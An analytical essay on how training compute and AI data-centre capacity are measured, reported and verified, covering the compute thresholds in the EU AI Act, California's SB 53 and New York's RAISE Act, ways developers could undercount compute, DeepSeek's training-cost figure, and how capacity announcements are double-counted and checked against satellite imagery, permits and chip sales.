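Training compute is one of the few AI indicators written into law. A company near a legal threshold gains by reporting less compute, as with user counts under the Digital Services Act. Companies usually have the opposite incentive for data centres, because announcing an enormous new site impresses investors and customers.

### The thresholds in three laws

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (European Commission, *Article 51*). Its developer must then assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and secure the model. The Commission can also place a model below this threshold in the same class. The criteria include benchmark results, the number of registered end-users, and whether at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to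 the model (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. A developer above that threshold is a "frontier developer". One that also had more than $500 million of gross revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and must publish a safety framework, among other duties. The wording is nearly identical in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the California law, and in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

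| Law | Threshold | Who works out the figure | Who may check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations, or a Commission decision | The developer, which must notify the Commission | The Commission |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, plus $500 million of revenue for the strictest duties | The developer | The attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | The developer | The attorney general and a new state office |

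Only the EU clearly requires developers to report training compute to regulators. In California and New York, the report that accompanies a new model must include its release date, languages and intended uses, but not its training compute. New York's new office may ask for more. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to update the definitions, and must consider whether outsiders can verify which developers are covered.

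The revenue test is easier to check, especially for a listed company, but it relies on past revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to *AI: Anthropic's S-1* (Parekh, 2026). If SB 53 had been in force in 2025, Anthropic's 2024 revenue would have exempted it from the strictest duties, although it was already a leading developer. Neither law defines "gross revenues", so how a developer accounts for sales through cloud providers could decide whether it crosses the threshold.

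New York's RAISE Act originally used a $100 million threshold for compute spending to decide which developers were large. It also covered some smaller models trained on the outputs of larger ones, according to JD Supra. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the state then switched to California's revenue test. Outsiders can verify revenue more easily than compute spending, but the amended text no longer mentions models trained on another model's outputs.

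### Estimating compute from the model

For a model that uses all its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on every token, a good approximation is

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in training. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

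6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is above the EU's threshold and below California's.

A model's parameter count alone is a poor guide to its training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give estimates of training compute for eight small models. By these estimates, one with 1 billion parameters took almost nine times as much compute as another with 3.8 billion.

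Anyone can count the parameters of a model whose files are public, but the number of training tokens has to come from the developer. If the developer reports half the true number, the estimate of training compute halves too. For models that run only on the developer's servers, outsiders usually know neither the parameter count nor the token count.

The formula can also be badly wrong for models that use only some of their parameters on each token, if it counts all of them. V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the parameters in use gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold, while counting all of them gives 6.0 × 10²⁵, six times the threshold. The smaller figure is correct because the unused parameters add almost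 no arithmetic.

### Estimating compute from the hardware

The other method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the time they ran, and their utilization, which is the fraction of the top speed they achieved. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so utilization is well below 100%. Suppose 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, run for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 40% utilization:

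20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

An outsider may be able to estimate the number of chips from a data centre's size, but will probably have to guess how long the training run lasted and what utilization the chips achieved. If the run could have lasted 60 to 120 days at 30% to 50% utilization, the estimate of training compute ranges from 3.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ operations. The high end is just over California's threshold, and the low end is less than a third of it.

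Even a chip's top speed is uncertain, because chips run faster with less precise numbers. The Commission's example for Nvidia's H100 uses 989 trillion operations a second, while Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses 1,979 trillion for 8-bit numbers. The EU guidelines count operations equally at any precision, so an outsider who doesn't know which format a developer used could misestimate the total by a factor of two.

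The two methods are most useful together. If the estimate for a model were 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP based on disclosed tokens and 6.2 × 10²⁵ based on chips, the chips might have run at 23% utilization instead of the assumed 40%, or spent some of the time on other work. The developer might also have trained on more tokens than it disclosed. A regulator that saw such a gap could ask the developer which explanations apply.

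Large developers have little chance of staying under these thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, a data center that SpaceXAI owns in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.1 million H100s. A single training run using all of it at 40% utilization would pass the EU's threshold in about three hours and California's in about 32 hours. Undercounting would mostly help smaller developers and companies that train compact models.

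### Which operations count

The EU guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. They tell developers to count, as a general rule, all computation that contributed to a model's capabilities. This includes the computation used in later stages of training and in generating synthetic data, which is training material that another model generated. If a developer generates 100 examples and keeps the best 10, it has to count the computation used to generate all 100.

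There are several exceptions:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- testing a finished model
- exploratory research and failed experiments
- training a larger "parent" model whose outputs then teach the new one (a technique called distillation)
- training auxiliary models, such as those that grade the new model's answers

These exceptions are mostly sensible, since a developer can't know how much computation went into every public text it uses. But they also let a developer lower its countable total without changing its model. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ operations for training and another 4 × 10²⁴ to generate private synthetic data. Its total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ is over the threshold. If it published the data, the countable total would fall to 8 × 10²⁴. However, few developers would want to give rivals their training data.

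Distillation is a cheaper way to stay under the threshold. The student model's count leaves out the compute used to train its parent, even if the student is nearly as capable. For example, the parent might take 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train and the student only 2 × 10²⁴. The developer must still count the compute used to generate private training examples for the student. A low count does not guarantee an exemption, because the Commission can designate the student on other grounds, such as benchmark results.

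SB 53 and the RAISE Act count compute from the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to the model. Neither mentions synthetic data. A developer could therefore report different training compute totals for the same model to EU and California regulators without contradicting itself.

The EU also accepts a compute estimate if, in the developer's best judgment, it is within 30% of the true figure, with the error measured as a share of the reported figure. A developer that reports just under 10²⁵ could have used almost 1.3 × 10²⁵ and still have made a valid estimate. It must keep monitoring its compute and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has passed the threshold or will pass it.

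I have found no public case in which a developer under-reported compute to escape one of these laws.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek's technical report on V3 put the cost of training at $5.576 million. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek priced at an assumed rental rate of $2 an hour. Many readers took the total as the cost of developing a leading AI model and compared it with the billions that American companies were spending.

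The report stated that the figure covered only the official training run and left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also assumed that the chips were rented. Buying the 2,048 chips used in the run would have cost about $61 million, at an assumed $30,000 each.

The number of chip-hours was plausible. At the H100's lower top speed, which DeepSeek's chips shared, they would have needed about 33% utilization to perform the 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations that the first method gives. DeepSeek's figure was reasonable for the final run, but it misled people who took it to cover the model's whole development. The legal definitions of training compute also leave out most of the research that makes a final run possible.

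### The four questions for training compute

The developer holds the logs of its training runs. If it rents chips, its cloud provider also has records of how many it used and for how long, but may not know which model the chips trained. The European Commission can demand information and test models itself, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An analysis for the California Legislature describes the state's SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

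A developer can easily understate its training compute by leaving some of it out of a spreadsheet. The main deterrent is the risk of a fine or of an employee reporting the omission. The developer can also choose how to estimate compute and how to classify borderline work, though in the EU it has to describe its estimation method.

The provider's billing records are the best independent evidence of how much compute a developer used. Satellite images of data centres are much less useful. They can suggest the most a developer could have used, but at a large site that maximum is so far above the thresholds that it would not expose an undercount.

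### From an announcement to a running data center

A company's data centre capacity can mean four things. *Announced* capacity is what it plans to build. *Contracted* capacity is what it has signed agreements for. *Built* capacity has buildings, power and chips in place, and *running* capacity is the part in use. A company might announce 5 gigawatts (GW), sign contracts for 2, finish 1 and use 0.7 on an average day.

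The computing capacity announced in a deal can be much larger than that of any one existing data center. In an agreement with Amazon, Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years for "up to" 5 GW, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). The largest data center Epoch AI knows of, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1 GW.

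Construction can also stop. Satellite images showed that Microsoft had paused the second phase of a data center in Wisconsin in January 2025. Evidence of financing makes an announcement more credible. In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when it had less than $9 billion of annualized revenue. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) identified nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the project, though this lending doesn't guarantee that every building will open on time.

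Companies can also choose which measure of power to report. IT power supplies the computers, while facility power also includes cooling and other overheads. The 96 data centers in Epoch AI's database have 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power, so a company could make the same building sound about 30% larger by reporting facility power. Average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of capacity, or roughly 12 to 16 GW for these sites.

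The amount of computing a gigawatt supports varies between sites and over time. New Carlisle has 10% more IT power than Colossus 2 but about a quarter less computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that IT power at a Google site in Nebraska will rise by two thirds by the third quarter of 2028, while its computing capacity more than quadruples. Using power to track AI computing there would greatly underestimate its growth.

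### One site in three companies' totals

Suppose a cloud company builds a data center with 1 GW of IT power for an AI developer. By Epoch AI's general estimate, this costs $38 billion, of which $26 billion goes on servers and networking. If the developer agrees to pay $60 billion over several years to use the site, three companies can announce it:

| Company | What it announces | Money | Capacity |
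|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supplier | An order for equipment | $26 billion | 1 GW |
| Cloud company | A new data center | $38 billion | 1 GW |
| AI developer | A contract for computing power | $60 billion | 1 GW |
| Sum of the announcements | | $124 billion | 3 GW |

Only one gigawatt of capacity exists, and it cost $38 billion to build. Each entry is accurate, but the total counts the same capacity more than once, as happens with deposit receipts in decentralized finance.

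Announcements of computing capacity sometimes overlap, so someone compiling a list from headlines could easily count the same capacity twice. For example, Anthropic announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of Google's TPU chips, starting in 2027. Tom's Hardware reported the same capacity as an expansion of Broadcom's deal and put it at 3.5 GW.

### Commitments of $3 trillion and $800 billion

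*Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion of future spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. 凤凰网's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026) breaks this down into $1.3 trillion of future lease payments and $1.9 trillion of other purchases.

The companies' totals cover more than data centres. Meta's includes consumer devices, and Alphabet's and Amazon's include content licences. The companies also define their totals differently. Nearly half of Meta's total of more than $800 billion is for data centre leases that have not begun, some of which last 30 years. If Meta spread $400 billion evenly over 30 years, it would pay about $13 billion a year.

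The count leaves out leases that have already begun, so it might fall just as new data centers open and their leases begin.

Actual capital spending is lower than the commitments but growing quickly. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent $165.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 87% more than a year earlier, according to a broker's report cited in 金融界's *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026). The commitments equal nearly five years of spending at that rate, about $660 billion a year, though the comparison is loose because they also include Oracle's and stretch over decades.

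Part of the growth in commitments since July comes from adding Oracle to the count. In July, Bloomberg had counted almost $2.4 trillion across only four companies, according to 华尔街见闻's *美国四大科技巨头竞逐AI，支出承诺总计超2万亿美元*. Some of the growth was real, since Alphabet's own total rose from $902 billion to over $1 trillion.

Anthropic's share filing lists about $800 billion of computing commitments. Parekh reports that these include about $161 billion for five-year leases of Google's chips through Broadcom and about $115 billion for Google Cloud. The chip leases average $32 billion a year, whereas Anthropic's computing costs in the second quarter of 2026 were equivalent to about $22 billion a year. At the end of June, Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover about a sixth of its commitments.

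Adding Anthropic's $800 billion to the $3 trillion would count some computing power twice. Google's and Amazon's commitments probably include equipment and buildings that they need to serve Anthropic. The overlap is less than $800 billion because Anthropic's payments also cover electricity, its suppliers' profits and equipment the suppliers already own. Outsiders can't calculate the overlap without seeing the contracts.

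### How Epoch AI measures a data center

Data centres are hard to hide because the latest AI chips produce so much heat that most large sites have rows of cooling equipment outside or on the roof. Epoch AI finds sites through news reports and satellite images, then looks for cooling units, backup generators and a substation, which connects the site to the electricity grid. Older images show when builders cleared the land and finished each roof.

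Epoch AI then estimates power from the cooling equipment. It has studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how capacity depends on the number and size of their fans. The estimate is

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers at one building in Omaha, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the flow of cooling water as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

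Estimates for other sites are less certain. Product specifications suggest that true cooling capacity could be half or double the estimate. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, such as one based on the number of chips, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. But Epoch AI had adjusted its model using the same comparison data, so errors may be larger for new sites. Epoch AI expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, which for a 500 MW estimate means roughly 360 to 700 MW.

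Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Wisconsin site and calculated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The method also works poorly for standard Amazon buildings, whose cooling is hard to see from above.

Epoch AI estimates a data centre's computing capacity from its power capacity, and usually has to infer which chips the site uses. It assumes that a company installs chips about three months after buying them. A wrong guess could change the estimate a lot, since Colossus 2 has about 50% more computing capacity per megawatt than New Carlisle.

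Epoch AI estimated on December 3, 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The world total could therefore be 1.3 to 3.3 times the database's total. Coverage was up from September, when Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put it at 44%, across 86 sites, so some of the increase in the database's totals comes from finding more sites.

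Gaps in coverage affect the figures for the largest site less, because a record-breaking data centre is hard to miss. The record for IT power has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024. The record for computing capacity has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, or more than threefold per year. The evidence for these trends includes satellite images and permits as well as company announcements.

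Analysts can still disagree about individual sites. *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI lists New Carlisle as the first site to reach 1 GW, while the research company SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth. SemiAnalysis sells its model to clients, so outsiders can't easily find out why the rankings differ. Epoch AI publishes its methods, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that these methods don't explain in detail how to analyze satellite images.

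### Permits, grid connections and chip sales

Companies usually need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application often states how many there will be and how powerful they are. This can reveal a site's planned size before construction starts. But plans change, and at some of the largest sites the generators could supply only part of the load.

A request to connect to the electricity grid is weak evidence, because a company can approach several utilities before it chooses a location. A finished substation is much stronger evidence. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six sources, including reported power capacity and its own cooling and chip estimates. The figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

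Chip sales limit how much capacity can be running. A chip that uses 1,000 watts needs about 1,740 watts once the rest of the equipment is included, so 1 GW of IT power can supply about 575,000 of them. If a company said it was running 1 GW but had obtained only 300,000 such chips, they could use only slightly more than half of that power. Chip sales don't show how much capacity is actually running, because chips can be kept in storage until a building or power connection is ready.

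Audited capital spending shows whether a company has spent money, but seldom on which site. It includes warehouses and offices, and it can miss leased buildings. Still, if spending stayed flat while announcements tripled, that would be good reason to doubt the announcements. Spending is currently rising. Epoch AI found that investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US economic output in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share.

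### What hardware leaves out

A data centre's capacity does not show what its owner uses it for. The same chips can train a new model, run experiments or answer customers' questions, and some may be idle. Epoch AI often doesn't know which company uses a site, since many rental agreements are secret. It lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as speculative.

Capacity is also a poor measure of how efficiently a developer uses its chips. If a developer finds a method that needs half as much compute, it can train an equally good model on half the chips. A forecaster who watched only hardware would miss that improvement and would overestimate a developer that wasted its chips on failed runs.

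These are good objections to ranking developers by their data centers, but they apply less to estimates of what training runs are possible. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. A training run that needed all of Colossus 2 for a month would take that site more than a year at the same utilization, however its owner divided up the work.

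### The four questions for data centers

An AI company holds the contracts and records of how much computing it uses, while utilities know how much electricity it draws. Anyone who can pay for satellite images can see the data centres.

A company can announce another gigawatt of data centre capacity at almost no cost, especially if it promises only "up to" that amount. Building a gigawatt costs about $38 billion. A company could inflate estimates based on satellite images by building the shell and cooling without buying the chips, but by Epoch AI's figures even that would cost about $12 billion.

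Companies choose which projects to publicize, whether to quote power for the IT equipment or for the whole facility, and whether to include sites they have only discussed. But they can't easily hide a large site that is already built or remove a permit from a public database.

Electricity consumption would be the best independent record of running capacity if utilities published it for individual sites. Until they do, the most reliable estimates are for sites where the cooling equipment, permits and number of chips all imply about the same capacity.
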